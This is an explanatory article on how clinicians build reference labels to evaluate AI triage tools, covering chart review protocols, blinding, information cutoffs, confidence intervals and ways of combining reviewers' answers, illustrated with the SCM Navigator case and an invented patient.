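# Reference labels for evaluating clinical AI triage: chart review, consensus and reviewer disagreement

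## What is a reference label, and why does a triage tool need one?

Triage means sorting patients by how soon they need care or which service should provide it. Nurses do it when patients arrive at an emergency department. Clinic staff do it with messages in a shared inbox, and hospital physicians do it when they check tomorrow's operating list for patients whose other illnesses will need attention. Hospitals now use AI tools for parts of this work. Many of these tools are built on large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, because an LLM can read the free text of a medical record and return a category.

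To measure how often a triage tool is right, someone must first decide the right answer for each case. The *reference standard*, commonly called the "gold standard", is the best available method for deciding it, and the *reference label* is the answer that method gives for a particular case. The tool's answer counts as correct if it matches the label and as an error if it doesn't, even when the label itself is wrong. Every accuracy figure for a triage tool therefore depends on the labels used, which are usually the opinions of a few clinicians.

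### What triage tools produce

Emergency departments have the most established triage scale. Nurses in many US departments use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which runs from 1 for the most urgent patients to 5 for the least. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) describes the index as a rating of both severity and the resources the patient will probably need, so each score is partly a prediction. An AI tool for this setting returns a number on the same scale, sometimes with other output. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026) tested two tools meant for people at home deciding where to seek care. Each produced an ESI level, a list of possible diagnoses, advice for the patient and a summary for the clinician.

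Gatto, Seegmiller and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking*, knew of no accepted standard for urgency outside emergency medicine, so they wrote a six-level scale for patient messages with a team of clinicians. They also point out that clinicians of different specialties, experience and regions mean different things by "urgent", which makes fixed categories hard to use across clinics. Their models therefore compare two messages at a time and pick the more urgent one. A program runs every pair and sorts the inbox by how often each message is picked.

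Other message tools use categories. In *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked whether a message contained a hazard and what to do about it, on an eight-point scale from self-care to emergency services. In February 2026, Duke's health-innovation group, DIHI, described a tool at the university's endocrinology clinics that predicts what each message is about. The triage nurse sees the predicted category before opening the message and can set aside scheduling requests and forms.

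A tool can also sort patients by whether they qualify for a particular hospital service. Its output is then yes or no, perhaps with a "maybe" option. The Shah Lab's *ChatEHR* page lists several such tools at Stanford, including one that screens 600 charts to find the 10 to 40 patients eligible for inpatient hospice care.

### Counting hits and misses

When the answer is yes or no, four counts describe everything a tool did. Basu and colleagues collected 2,000 text messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes, and three physicians labelled 165 of them as hazards. One of the configurations in that August 2026 study was a "high-recall first-stage screen", set to flag generously and leave the sorting to a clinician. Its published rates work out to these counts:

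| | Label: hazard | Label: no hazard |
|---|---|---|
| **Tool flags the message** | 141 true positives | 1,317 false positives |
| **Tool does not flag it** | 24 false negatives | 518 true negatives |

*Sensitivity* is the share of truly positive cases that the tool flags, here 141 of 165, or 85%. *Specificity* is the share of truly negative cases that it leaves unflagged, here 518 of 1,835, or 28%. Each is calculated from one column of the table, which contains all the cases with the same label.

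A nurse looking at a flagged message needs to reason in the other direction, from the tool's output to the label. The *positive predictive value* is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive, here 141 of 1,458, or about 10%. The *negative predictive value* is the share of unflagged cases that are truly negative, here 518 of 542, or about 96%. That is only slightly higher than the 92% of all messages that were harmless.

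Predictive values also depend on how common hazards are among the cases. Basu and colleagues had a comparison set of 41 scenarios written by physicians, 27 of them hazards. A screen with the same sensitivity and specificity would have a positive predictive value of roughly 70% on that set and 10% on the real messages, because hazards make up a smaller share of the real messages.

On a triage scale with several levels, *undertriage* is rating a case as less urgent than its reference label, which can delay treatment for someone who is very ill. *Overtriage* is rating it as more urgent, which takes staff and beds away from other patients. Heerschap and colleagues tested a tool on 10,030 past emergency visits, leaving the whole judgement to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. In their November 2026 results, the tool matched the triage nurse's recorded level in 57.5% of visits, undertriaged 13.1% and overtriaged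 29.5%.

How much of that counts as failure depends on the scoring rule. Heerschap and colleagues also computed an "acceptable accuracy" that counts a rating one level too urgent as correct, and by that measure the same GPT-5.2 tool scored 86.1%. The overall undertriage rate also doesn't show how often the tool underrated the most urgent patients. Among patients whom the nurse had put at level 1, the tool gave 67.1% a less urgent level, nearly always by one step. All the visits ended in admission to hospital and only 43 carried a level of 4 or 5, so the figures mostly describe sicker patients and provide almost no evidence about patients who could have stayed at home.

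### Why no test settles the answer

Researchers who build an AI system to find cancer on a scan can often check it against a biopsy, whose result does not depend on the radiologist's opinion. Triage rarely has an equivalent test, because a triage decision is about what to do with the information available at the time. For example, a patient who arrives with crushing chest pain should be seen quickly, and that decision is still right if blood tests later rule out a heart attack.

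Even a perfect diagnosis would not fully determine how urgently a patient needs care. Heerschap and colleagues simulated 12 cases of stroke, heart attack and pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung) and ran each one 20 times. The first tool, which used GPT-5.2, named the condition as its main diagnosis in 165 of 240 runs. The second, in which a statistical model chose the urgency level and GPT-5.2 wrote the text, did so in 108. Yet the second tool's usual urgency level matched the reference in 8 of the 12 cases, compared with 6 for the first. Twelve cases are too few to rank the tools, but they show that a tool can get the urgency right without identifying the disease, and the reverse.

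Eligibility for a service also depends on the hospital's rules. If a service does not cover intensive care, a patient bound for intensive care is not eligible, however ill. The correct label for the same record could therefore be yes in one hospital and no in another, and a laboratory test cannot determine which applies.

So studies of triage tools fall back on a substitute, and there are three in common use.

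One source of reference labels is a panel of clinicians who do a *chart review*: they read the patient's existing record and answer a set question about the patient. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence for Gatekeeping in Referrals to Specialized Care* used this method for referrals from primary care in Porto Alegre, Brazil, where gatekeepers decide which patients go on to a specialist. Two internal medicine physicians judged every referral separately, then discussed the ones they disagreed on until they reached consensus. The study scored both the AI model and the human gatekeepers against that consensus. A panel's answer can be used to score staff as well as AI because it is separate from the decision staff made at the time. However, chart review takes a lot of clinicians' time, and the panel members have usually never met the patient.

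The decision made in routine care is easier to obtain because it is already in the record. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) uses the triage nurse's ESI level as ground truth for visits to a Boston hospital. Gatto and colleagues inferred urgency from clinicians' replies to patients, placing a message in the most urgent level if the reply told the patient to go to the emergency department. Such labels can cover many thousands of cases, but they also reflect information that the clinician had and the tool did not. The nurses in the data that Heerschap and colleagues used could see the patient and had vital signs such as heart rate and blood pressure, while the tools had neither. A nurse and a tool may therefore disagree because they had different information, even if neither made a mistake.

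The third substitute is the patient's later outcome, meaning admission, intensive care or death. Heerschap and colleagues explored this option, which looks the most objective, but decided against it as their main measure because a patient can be rightly rated as urgent, get treatment in time, and therefore never need intensive care. Scoring by outcome would count that correct rating as a false alarm, and this would happen more often in better hospitals. Admission and death also depend on the patient's other illnesses, on later treatment and on how readily a given hospital admits people.

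### Accuracy or agreement

Chen, Mermel and Liu (2021) argue in *Evaluation of artificial intelligence on a reference standard based on subjective interpretation* that a study using one of these substitutes for the truth sometimes should not speak of accuracy at all. The three worked at Google Health and wrote mainly about AI for medical images, but their argument also applies fairly well to triage.

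Chen and colleagues define a reference standard as the best available method for telling whether a patient has the condition in question. AI researchers usually call this "ground truth". A developer cannot declare a reference standard, because what qualifies depends on the opinion and practice of medical, laboratory and regulatory professionals. It may be a widely agreed gold standard or, failing that, a proxy that correlates highly with the clinical outcome. If a study compares its tool with something that meets neither condition, Chen and colleagues hold that it should report *agreement* with the comparison method instead of accuracy, sensitivity and specificity.

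In the table of messages above, 141 out of 165 is the same fraction whether it is called sensitivity or agreement. "Sensitivity" implies that the tool missed the other 24 hazards, while "agreement" implies only that the tool and the physicians disagreed on those 24 messages, and leaves open who was right. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* treats the two as separate calculations, with one appendix for sensitivity and specificity and another for agreement.

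The definition can be read loosely or strictly, though, and the choice matters for triage. If there is no better method than having three physicians read the same message, then their reading is arguably the best available, and researchers may still call the result "accuracy". On a stricter reading, a panel that the profession has not accepted and that nobody has checked against outcomes would not qualify. Chen and colleagues leave the decision to the profession, which has not made one for most kinds of triage outside the emergency department. Researchers mostly use the vocabulary of accuracy anyway. Heerschap and colleagues do so while calling the nurse's ESI level a practical but imperfect reference, which seems an honest compromise. The safest habit for a reader is to add the reference each time, as in sensitivity *against three physicians' labels* or accuracy *against the nurse's recorded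 level*.

### SCM Navigator

One tool has been through more than one of these yardsticks, which makes it a useful case to follow closely. Surgical co-management (SCM) is an arrangement in which hospitalists, physicians who specialise in the care of hospital inpatients, share responsibility for surgical patients with complicated medical histories. Someone has to pick those patients out, and at many hospitals a physician does it by hand. Wang, Keyes and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment and Evaluation of an EHR-integrated, Large Language Model-Powered Tool*, describe how Stanford Health Care automated the first pass. (EHR stands for electronic health record.)

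The tool, SCM Navigator, reviews the next day's operations in neurosurgery, orthopaedics, and ear, nose and throat surgery. For each patient, software pulls the anaesthesia team's pre-operative evaluation note and the current medication list from the record. An LLM (OpenAI's o3-mini in the version Stanford deployed) compares them with sixteen written criteria, such as a past stroke, heart failure, diabetes, dementia or cancer treatment. It then marks the patient Affirmative, Maybe (a weaker flag for borderline cases) or Negative for co-management and gives a short explanation with evidence from the chart. Patients going home the same day or under the care of an outside medical group, for example, get a Negative from scheduling and administrative data regardless of their health.

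A hospitalist sees the mark and the explanation in the record and answers Yes or No when asked whether they expect to co-manage the patient. The hospitalist can overrule the tool.

The criteria show that the right answer can depend on the hospital. Published research supports some of them, including stroke and heart failure. Others, such as a recent asthma flare-up or treatment with biologic drugs, are based on the experience of Stanford's co-management physicians.

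Wang and colleagues first compared the tool with labels from two attending physicians and a medical student, who reviewed 232 past cases, labeled each Affirmative, Maybe or Negative, and settled disagreements by discussion. After the launch in September 2025, the reference label was instead the Yes or No that treating hospitalists recorded during normal work, with the tool's recommendation available. To match these two-valued answers, they counted both Affirmative and Maybe as positive because either flag calls for human review.

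Wang and colleagues call the panel's labels the gold standard and the hospitalists' decisions the reference standard, and report sensitivity and specificity against each. The panel judged whether a patient was eligible, while the hospitalists said whether they expected to take the patient on. That decision can also depend on staffing, personal style, or whether the patient will go to intensive care, where the service does not consult. Chen and colleagues' argument implies that the figures from after the launch are better read as measures of agreement.

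Physicians in the study then reopened the charts of patients whom the tool had marked Negative but the hospitalist had wanted, along with a sample of those the tool had flagged but the hospitalist had declined, and judged again who had been right. They did not reopen the charts on which the tool and the hospitalist had agreed.

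## How do reviewers turn a patient record into a label?

Wang and colleagues' panel had to label each surgical patient's record Affirmative, Maybe or Negative. Researchers set out how reviewers should do this in a *protocol*, a written plan that covers what question to answer, which charts to review, how to handle conflicting notes and when to stop reading. They make most of these choices before anyone opens a chart, and a different choice can change a record's label.

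An invented patient shows how. Mrs Hale is 66 and is due to have a knee replacement on Tuesday. At 4 pm on Monday an AI tool reads her record to decide whether a hospitalist should co-manage her. Four things in the record bear on her lungs:

- a pre-operative note in which the anaesthetist listed "asthma" among her past illnesses, with no detail
- a medication list with two blood pressure drugs and no inhaler
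- a five-year-old letter from a lung specialist who found normal breathing tests and doubted the diagnosis
- a note from an urgent care visit five weeks ago, when a nurse heard wheezing, handed her an inhaler and arranged a short course of steroid tablets

On Wednesday night, the day after the operation, Mrs Hale becomes short of breath. Her physician later writes "asthma attack" in the discharge summary.

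### The question and the size of the unit

"Does Mrs Hale have asthma?" is a poor question because one of Stanford's criteria for co-management is a recent asthma flare-up, and a reviewer needs to know what counts as recent. If the protocol asks whether the patient had a flare-up in the three months before surgery, the old letter matters less and the urgent care note matters a lot. The reviewer still has to decide whether wheezing plus steroid tablets counts as a flare-up when nobody at the clinic wrote the word "asthma".

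The answer categories need the same care. If the form offers only yes and no, a reviewer who finds nothing about flare-ups will probably tick no, and the label will look the same as one for a patient whose physician wrote "no flare-ups this year". A third category can separate the two, but reviewers may not use it consistently. In *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025), clinicians checked statements about 100 intensive care patients against the patients' notes and marked each one Supported, Not Supported (contradicted or only partly supported by the notes) or Not Addressed (absent from them). Among short claims from model-written text that at least one clinician had marked Not Supported, pairs of clinicians agreed only 34% of the time. Selecting claims this way favours disputed ones, so a low figure was likely, but the clinicians clearly found the two negative answers hard to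 tell apart. The study also tested an AI system that used the model Llama 3.1 70B. Merging the two negative categories raised the system's agreement with the clinicians' labels on human-written text by 10 to 15%, with no change to the model.

Chung and colleagues also varied how much text a clinician judged at once. Some statements were whole sentences, while others were single claims that a language model had pulled out of the text, such as "The patient has a history of COPD" (a chronic lung disease). The text came from summaries of the hospital stay, half of them written by the patients' own clinicians and half by a model. Three clinicians judged each of the 13,290 statements, and this is how often they agreed:

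| Who wrote the summary | Short single claims | Whole sentences |
|---|---|---|
| A language model | 88.5% | 84.7% |
| A clinician | 73.3% | 66.6% |

Agreement is 88.5% for claims in model-written text and 66.6% for sentences in clinician-written text. Most of this 22-point gap comes from who wrote the text. Agreement is 15.2 points lower for clinician-written claims than for model-written ones, and 18.1 points lower for sentences. Using sentences instead of claims lowers agreement by 3.8 points for model-written text and 6.7 points for clinician-written text.

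The likely reason is that the clinicians who wrote the original summaries knew things the reviewers could not check, because they had talked to the patient and read notes from other wards. The dataset held mainly intensive care notes, imaging reports and heart reports. The model wrote its summaries from the same notes the reviewers received.

Whether reviewers label whole sentences or single claims still matters, for a reason that also applies to triage. A sentence such as "She has asthma, uses no inhaler and wheezed last month" contains three claims but gets one label, so two reviewers can agree on what the chart says and still label the sentence differently when only two of the claims are right. Clinicians also write in fragments and instructions. Chung and colleagues found that 19.8% of the sentences from human-written summaries made no checkable statement, against 0.4% of the claims extracted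 from the same summaries. Some of the benefit of short claims may therefore come from a model tidying up the wording.

The question "Should a hospitalist co-manage Mrs Hale?" covers far more than any sentence in Chung and colleagues' study. Splitting it into one question per criterion would probably help reviewers agree, though that study tested fact-checking and its result may not fully transfer to clinical judgement. Someone then has to write a rule for combining the sixteen answers into one label, and writing it requires much of the judgement that splitting removed from the reviewers' task.

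### Choosing the charts

Researchers often find cases by searching for diagnosis codes, which hospitals attach to visits for billing and statistics. In *Leveraging LLMs for Structured Data Extraction from Unstructured Patient Records* (2025), Klusty, Solie and colleagues picked 100 patients at the University of Kentucky whose codes indicated a traumatic spinal cord injury. Experts who read the charts found that only 51% had had one, though the counts in the results table imply 61%. Codes also miss cases. In *Validating adverse events in administrative healthcare data in Ireland*, researchers found 302 complications, such as delirium and pneumonia, by reading charts, and the hospital's codes matched 31.8% of them. If nobody coded Mrs Hale's urgent care visit as asthma, a search by code would leave her out of the sample, and a triage tool is most likely to be wrong about patients with messy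 documentation like hers.

A random sample avoids this and keeps positive cases as common as they are in practice, but it yields very few of them when the condition is rare. In Klusty and colleagues' 100 charts, the experts found only six patients with a past stroke and two with a transient ischaemic attack, a brief stroke-like episode. To get more positives, researchers can divide the charts into groups and draw more heavily from the group where they expect to find them. They must then weight the results back to the original proportions before calculating predictive values.

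In *Critical Care–Specific vs General-Purpose Large Language Models in Emergency Intensive Care Unit*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) excluded patients whose diagnosis specialists still disputed after meeting to discuss it. This gives every remaining case a firm diagnosis but removes some of the hardest cases from the test.

### Rules for notes that disagree

Reviewers need a written manual because experienced clinicians follow different rules when notes conflict. Sivaraman, Turnham and colleagues (2026), in *"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?*, spent eight months with seven cancer research teams who were building tools to extract facts from charts. One researcher would take the date of a diagnosis only from a tissue sample or an operation, never from a provider's note. Another trusted a pathology report's diagnostic section over its clinical history section. Some thought the latest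 note usually had everything they needed, unless its writer had copied forward old, mistaken text. The teams expected projects to settle conflicts differently, case by case.

The "asthma" in Mrs Hale's pre-operative note may well be copied text. LITFL's *Retrospective Studies and Chart Reviews*, a guide on an emergency medicine teaching site, lists copying and default tick boxes among the sources of error in electronic records. The manual might therefore have reviewers count a bare entry in a list of past illnesses only if another note describes symptoms, a test or treatment. It might also have them disregard a drug's absence from the medication list, since staff do not always update the list. Under those rules, reviewers would label Mrs Hale "yes" because of the urgent care note. If the manual instead ranked a specialist's letter above all other notes, they would label her "no".

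Reviewers trained on the same manual, whichever it was, would probably agree about her. High agreement shows that they applied the same rules but is no evidence that the rules were right.

Reviewers also need rules for missing information, because some facts are almost never written explicitly in the record. One of the cancer researchers gave the example of performance status, a rating of how well a patient manages daily life. They taught students to infer it from mentions of walking aids or a nursing home address in the notes. A manual should list which inferences of this kind reviewers may make and when they should record "unknown". In *The impact of neighborhood deprivation on patients' unscheduled out-of-hours healthcare seeking behavior*, researchers in Ghent built such rules into an electronic form, so that nine student reviewers handled conflicting, ambiguous and missing data in the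 same way.

### Training and the pilot round

Reviewers usually need practice as well as a manual. For *What's in a Number*, a 2026 study of hospital transfers from US veterans' nursing homes, researchers sent a manual and a practice record to 11 reviewers, nearly all geriatricians. The reviewers then met for a day and a half to discuss that record and to label and discuss another. Over the next month, each labelled two more records alone, and the group discussed its disagreements on a call. All 11 then read the same five charts. They agreed 96% of the time on whether the decision to transfer the patient had been appropriate, which is close to a triage question, and 77% of the time on another item.

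Some teams require reviewers to reach a set level of agreement before the main review starts. In *Gender Disparities in Adverse Events Resulting From Low-Value Practices in Family Practice*, 40 reviewers in Spain rated the same cases until their kappa, which measures agreement beyond that expected by chance, reached 0.84. Researchers should check kappa separately for each question, because an average can hide large differences. In *Improved accuracy of co-morbidity coding over time after the introduction of ICD-10*, two research nurses tested themselves on 50 charts before the main review. Their kappa across 30 conditions ranged from −0.04, which is no better than chance, to 1.00, which is perfect agreement.

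A pilot also tests the manual. If two reviewers disagree about Mrs Hale because one relied on the specialist's letter, the team can add a rule about old letters. The team should then leave her record out of the final test set, because it wrote the rule with her case in mind. In *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice* (2026), five pain specialists practised on 25 chatbot answers to pilot questions that researchers had kept out of the final 60.

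In *Achieving high inter-rater reliability in establishing data labels*, Wu and colleagues (2024) gave six nurses a detailed manual and four rounds of training, then had them extract 20 long-term conditions and 18 types of adverse event from 70 charts. Agreement was high, with an overall kappa of 0.80 (95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.82) and values between 0.70 and 0.87 in each phase. Wu and colleagues plausibly credit the manual and the training, but they report no comparison group of untrained nurses, so it is unclear how much of the agreement the training produced.

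*Comparing Medical Record Abstraction (MRA) Error Rates in an Observational Study* compares one project that used formal training and continuous checks with earlier studies that had reported neither. The project's reviewers made 104 to 257 errors per 10,000 fields, while rates in the earlier studies ranged from 70 to 2,784. The project's error rates were well below the average for the earlier studies, though at least one earlier team had a lower rate. The studies also differed in many ways besides training, so the comparison can't show how much training reduced errors.

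### Keeping reviewers blind

Blinding means hiding information that could bias reviewers towards a particular answer. When evaluating an AI tool, the most important information to hide is the tool's output. Suppose a reviewer opens Mrs Hale's chart and sees the tool's answer, "Affirmative: history of asthma, per pre-operative note". The reviewer will probably go to that note first and, finding the word there, may never read the specialist's letter.

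Reviewers sometimes see the output of the tool under test while they label records. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in extracting cognitive exam dates and scores*, medically trained reviewers created the reference labels by correcting the mistakes they noticed in ChatGPT's answers. In *Identification and validation of respiratory virus immunization using natural language processing*, two reviewers read each note independently, but their screen displayed visual aids based on the algorithm's output. Both designs save time but tend to favour the tool, because any error the reviewer overlooks becomes part of the reference label and counts as correct.

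Chung and colleagues were stricter, showing their clinicians one statement at a time without the summary it came from, and withholding whether a person or a model had written it. Zheng and colleagues did not tell their expert panel any model's diagnosis. Reviewers should also not see one another's answers, which is what *independent review* means, and ideally should not know what result the researchers hope for.

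Complete blinding is sometimes impossible. In *Understanding the biases to sepsis surveillance and quality assurance*, the physicians who reviewed charts could not see the diagnosis codes in the administrative database they were helping to check, but they saw the same kind of codes in the medical records. In *Effect of a multi-component palliative care intervention on goals of care discussions*, reviewers needed the date of a visit to find the right notes, and the date revealed whether the visit fell before or after the intervention. That study used reviewers who had no part in the parent trial, which removed a motive for bias, but they could still see the dates.

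### The information cutoff

Mrs Hale's discharge summary contains the clearest statement about asthma in her record, but her reviewer must not use it, because the tool ran on Monday at 4 pm and the attack came on Wednesday night. The *information cutoff* is the moment after which nothing in the record may count towards the label, and for her it should be the moment the tool ran. Without a cutoff, a tool that gave a reasonable answer on Monday's evidence could be marked wrong for failing to predict Wednesday's attack, and a tool that flagged her for a bad reason could be marked right.

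Zheng and colleagues used two reference diagnoses for each patient. They prepared two versions of the records of 184 patients from the emergency intensive care unit of a Shenzhen hospital. One version stopped 24 hours after admission to the unit, while the other ran to discharge and included later test results and specialists' opinions. They deleted passages that stated the diagnosis outright, such as the discharge diagnosis, but kept raw findings such as a pathologist's description of a tissue sample. Three senior intensive care physicians then gave one diagnosis based on the first day and another based on the whole stay, and the researchers scored each model's early and late answers against the matching reference.

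Giving models more of the patient record did not raise their scores. In results published in August 2026, DeepSeek V3.1 named the right main diagnosis for 68.5% of patients from the first day's data and 57.1% from the full record. GPT-5.1 went from 64.7% to 59.2%, and two other models also scored lower, though none of the drops was statistically significant. The early and late scores measure different tasks because the correct answer could change between them. A study that used only the final diagnosis would have marked some early answers wrong even though they fitted everything known on the first day. Triage tools are used early, so the early label is the relevant one for them.

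One weakness of the design is that the models received a file that ended at hour 24, while the physicians were told to consider only the first 24 hours of a record. A physician who has read later entries can't easily disregard them. It is safer to give reviewers the shortened record and show them the rest only after their answers are final.

LITFL warns that the time on an electronic entry can be later than the care it describes. If Mrs Hale's anaesthetist examined her at 3 pm but signed the note at 6 pm, the tool may not have had access to the note at 4 pm. A protocol should therefore base the cutoff on when an entry became visible in the record.

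### Writing down each decision

A label is more useful if the reviewer also records the evidence and rules behind it. Mrs Hale's entry might read: "yes; urgent care note, five weeks before surgery; rule on bare list entries; reviewer B; chart read to Monday 4 pm". Someone who later disputes the label can check one note and one rule instead of the whole chart. If the team adds its rule about old letters after 60 charts, it can also find and recheck the earlier labels that relied on such letters. According to *Adverse events toolkit. Medical record review methodology*, US government reviewers who read records for signs of patient harm kept a log of internal decisions for the whole review and held regular calls to agree on how to handle difficult points.

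Published studies have long left out most details of how reviewers worked. Gilbert, Lowenstein and colleagues (1996), in *Chart reviews in emergency medicine research*, searched three emergency medicine journals from 1989 to 1993 and found that 244 of 986 research articles relied on chart review. Nearly all of these (98%) described how they had selected cases, and 73% defined their variables. Only 18% mentioned training the reviewers, 11% a standard form, 4% monitoring the reviewers' work and 3% blinding them to the hypothesis. Only one article (0.4%) reported a statistical test of agreement between reviewers. A follow-up ten years later found such a test in 13% of studies, according to *Reliability of medical record abstraction by non-physicians for orthopedic research*. Griffey, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *Standard Elements in Studies of Adverse Events and Medical Error (SESAME)*,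 still describe reporting in research on medical error as often incomplete. These figures cover only what researchers reported. Some teams surely trained their reviewers without mentioning it, but a reader can't tell which.

### How many charts

The precision of a sensitivity figure depends on the number of truly positive cases. Suppose reviewers find 24 patients who should have co-management and the tool flags 21 of them. Its sensitivity is 21/24, or 87.5%. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true sensitivities that are reasonably compatible with that result. One common formula for it, Wilson's, uses the observed share *p*, the number of positive cases *n*, and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence:

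(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With *p* = 0.875 and *n* = 24, this becomes (0.955 ± 0.155) ÷ 1.160, which gives an interval from 69% to 96%. The Clopper–Pearson method, which Zheng and colleagues used, gives a slightly wider interval, from 68% to 97%. A result of 21 out of 24 could therefore come from a tool that misses about one patient in 25 or from one that misses almost one in three. Adding negative charts does not narrow this range. Both intervals assume that all 24 labels are correct.

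Perfect scores on small groups also need confidence intervals. In Zheng and colleagues' August 2026 results, Qiyuan 3.0.1, a model specialised for critical care, got all 10 cases of severe pancreatitis and all 17 of gastrointestinal bleeding right. The lower bounds of the Clopper–Pearson intervals are 69% and 80%. In Klusty and colleagues' December 2025 study, the model QwQ-32B found three of the six strokes, with an interval from 12% to 88%, which provides almost no information.

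To estimate a sensitivity of about 87.5% to within five percentage points either way, researchers need roughly 168 positive cases. If positives were as rare as strokes were in Klusty and colleagues' charts, researchers would have to read about 2,800 charts to find that many. Their experts spent about 30 minutes on each chart, so one reviewer would need about 1,400 hours, and a second independent reviewer would double that. In Chung and colleagues' study, 25 clinicians spent a total of 1,618 hours on the records of 100 patients.

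Researchers sometimes run a small pilot to estimate how many cases they need, but a small pilot can give a misleading estimate. Zheng and colleagues tested two of their models on 30 patients and reported 72% accuracy for Qiyuan 3.0.1 and 54% for GPT-5.1. They planned the main study to detect that 18-point gap. (In the same pilot, one model alone was right on seven cases and the other alone on four, which implies a gap of 10 points.) In the main study, with 184 patients, the gap was about five points, 64.1% against 59.2%, which was too small to distinguish from chance.

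## How are several reviewers' answers made into one label?

Suppose three reviewers separately read Mrs Hale's record to decide whether she had an asthma flare-up in the three months before surgery. Reviewer A finds the urgent care note and answers yes. Reviewer B finds it too, but trusts the specialist's old letter more and answers no. Reviewer C never opens the note and also answers no.

The study needs one label for her, which depends on how the team combines these answers. A majority vote gives "no", but a conversation might well give "yes", because C would at least see the missing note.

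### Talking while reading

In a synchronous review, the reviewers discuss each chart together as they label it. A can point out the urgent care note before C settles on an answer. If B has misread the manual's rule about old letters, the others can correct the mistake before B repeats it on later charts.

When reviewers read charts jointly, the team records only one answer per chart, so nobody can later calculate inter-rater agreement or tell whether three reviewers thought alike or two gave way to the third. In a survey of imaging studies from 1995, 13 of the 29 that used several readers relied entirely on joint reading, and many did not explain how the readers had reached consensus.

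A senior reviewer, or whoever speaks first, can sway the others. Shrestha, a physician and partner at Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get medical software through FDA review, advises against labelling every case in live meetings because one reader with a strong personality might bias the rest. Innolitics sells fast submissions, so it has a commercial reason to avoid meetings, but the concern is sensible. Stanford's panel for SCM Navigator consisted of two attending physicians and a medical student, and a student has an obvious reason to back down when disagreeing with an attending in a live discussion. If the student writes down an answer first, the disagreement is at least recorded.

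### Answering first, talking afterwards

Many teams therefore have reviewers label every chart independently and then meet to discuss the charts they disagree on. The file shows that Mrs Hale's chart first received one yes and two noes. If the reviewers note their reasons, it also shows that reviewer C changed their answer after reading the urgent care note.

Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards for evaluating machine learning*, measured how much discussion adds to a majority vote. Three retina specialists separately graded 1,958 photographs of the back of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the retina, on a five-step scale. They then discussed every image on which they had differed until all three agreed. Judged against that final consensus, each specialist's first answers caught between 74.4%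 and 82.1% of the moderate or worse cases. A majority vote of those answers caught 88.1%, and the other 11.9% were identified only through discussion.

The same three specialists produced the consensus, so these figures measure how far they moved from their first opinions. There was no outside test to show that their later opinions were right.

Some of the corrections were clearly improvements. Dust on a camera lens can look like a microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel that is an early sign of the disease, and the panel caught many of these false signs in discussion. Some specialists had been applying the wrong rule for swelling near the centre of the retina, counting fatty deposits up to two disc diameters away when the protocol's limit was one. The panel discovered this only after the independent grading and had to reassess every image that might show the swelling. They would probably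 have found the error much earlier in a synchronous review. A majority vote would have kept it wherever two of the three specialists shared it.

Other disagreements came from the scale itself rather than from mistakes. Its definitions did not clearly separate moderate from severe disease, so the three specialists agreed on more precise ones. Another panel could reasonably have chosen different definitions.

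### Votes and third reviewers

A majority vote combines the reviewers' independent answers without a meeting. Three reviewers always produce a majority on a yes-or-no question, but on a six-level urgency scale they can give three different answers. The protocol then needs another rule, such as taking the middle answer.

Voting removes mistakes that only one reviewer makes. If three reviewers each catch 78% of true cases and their misses are unrelated, the chance that at least two of them catch a given case is 0.78³ + 3 × 0.78² × 0.22, or about 88%. Krause and colleagues found almost exactly this gain. Voting does not remove a mistake that two of the three reviewers share, and reviewers who have learned the same bad habit will share many.

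Combining reviewers' answers into one label hides how close the result was unless the team keeps the individual answers. In one comparison of expert mammogram readers, at least two of three experts agreed on whether to recall the patient, and for which spot, in 95.1% of cancer cases, but all three agreed in only 55.2%.

A cheaper design has two reviewers read every chart and a third read only the ones on which they differ. On a yes-or-no question, this produces the same label as a majority vote of three, because a third vote can't change the result when the first two agree. This holds only if the third reviewer doesn't see the earlier answers. Shrestha still expects the FDA to ask more questions about this design than about three full readings. Three full readings leave a better record, because they show how often the third reviewer disagrees when the first two agree.

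The third reviewer is often more senior and sees both earlier answers. That helps with Mrs Hale, because the third reviewer can use A's answer to find the urgent care note. But one person's opinion then decides every case where the first two disagree. And if B and C had been her first two reviewers, they would have agreed on "no" and no third reviewer would have looked at her chart.

### Discussion in writing

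Reviewers can also discuss split cases without meeting. Software sends each case back to the reviewers in turn to reconsider until they agree. The file can record every changed answer, and before replying, a reviewer can look up a note that a colleague cites. A senior reviewer's opinion may still carry extra weight, unless the software hides who wrote what.

Ali, Basham and colleagues (2019), in *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy*, compared this with a face-to-face meeting. Five panels of three retina specialists graded the same 499 eye photographs. One panel met in person and four worked remotely. Two of the remote panels used a rubric based on individual features of the image. Each remote panel agreed very closely with the in-person panel. The weighted kappas, which penalise large differences more than small ones, were 0.948 and 0.943 without the rubric and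 0.921 and 0.963 with it. The panels with the rubric needed fewer rounds to agree. With a similar rubric for Mrs Hale, reviewers would mark wheezing, steroid treatment and the specialist's doubts separately, making it clear that C had missed something and that B had weighed the same facts differently.

Discussion seems to improve on a vote for some questions but not others. Duggan, Reicher and Shetty (2021), in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, had six radiologists look for six findings on 1,100 chest X-rays, first alone and then in two panels of three that discussed disagreements on a website. Majority voting made the labels more reproducible for all six findings. Discussion improved them further for enlarged hearts, fractures and collapsed lungs, especially by reducing misses. Two rounds of discussion settled most disagreements.

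Duggan and colleagues conclude that a team might choose a different method for each finding, including a "maximum sensitivity" rule, which labels a case positive if any reviewer does. The rule has some appeal for triage because one reviewer who spots an emergency outweighs two who miss it. But it also turns any single reviewer's false alarm into a reference label, so a tool that correctly ignores the false alarm is marked wrong.

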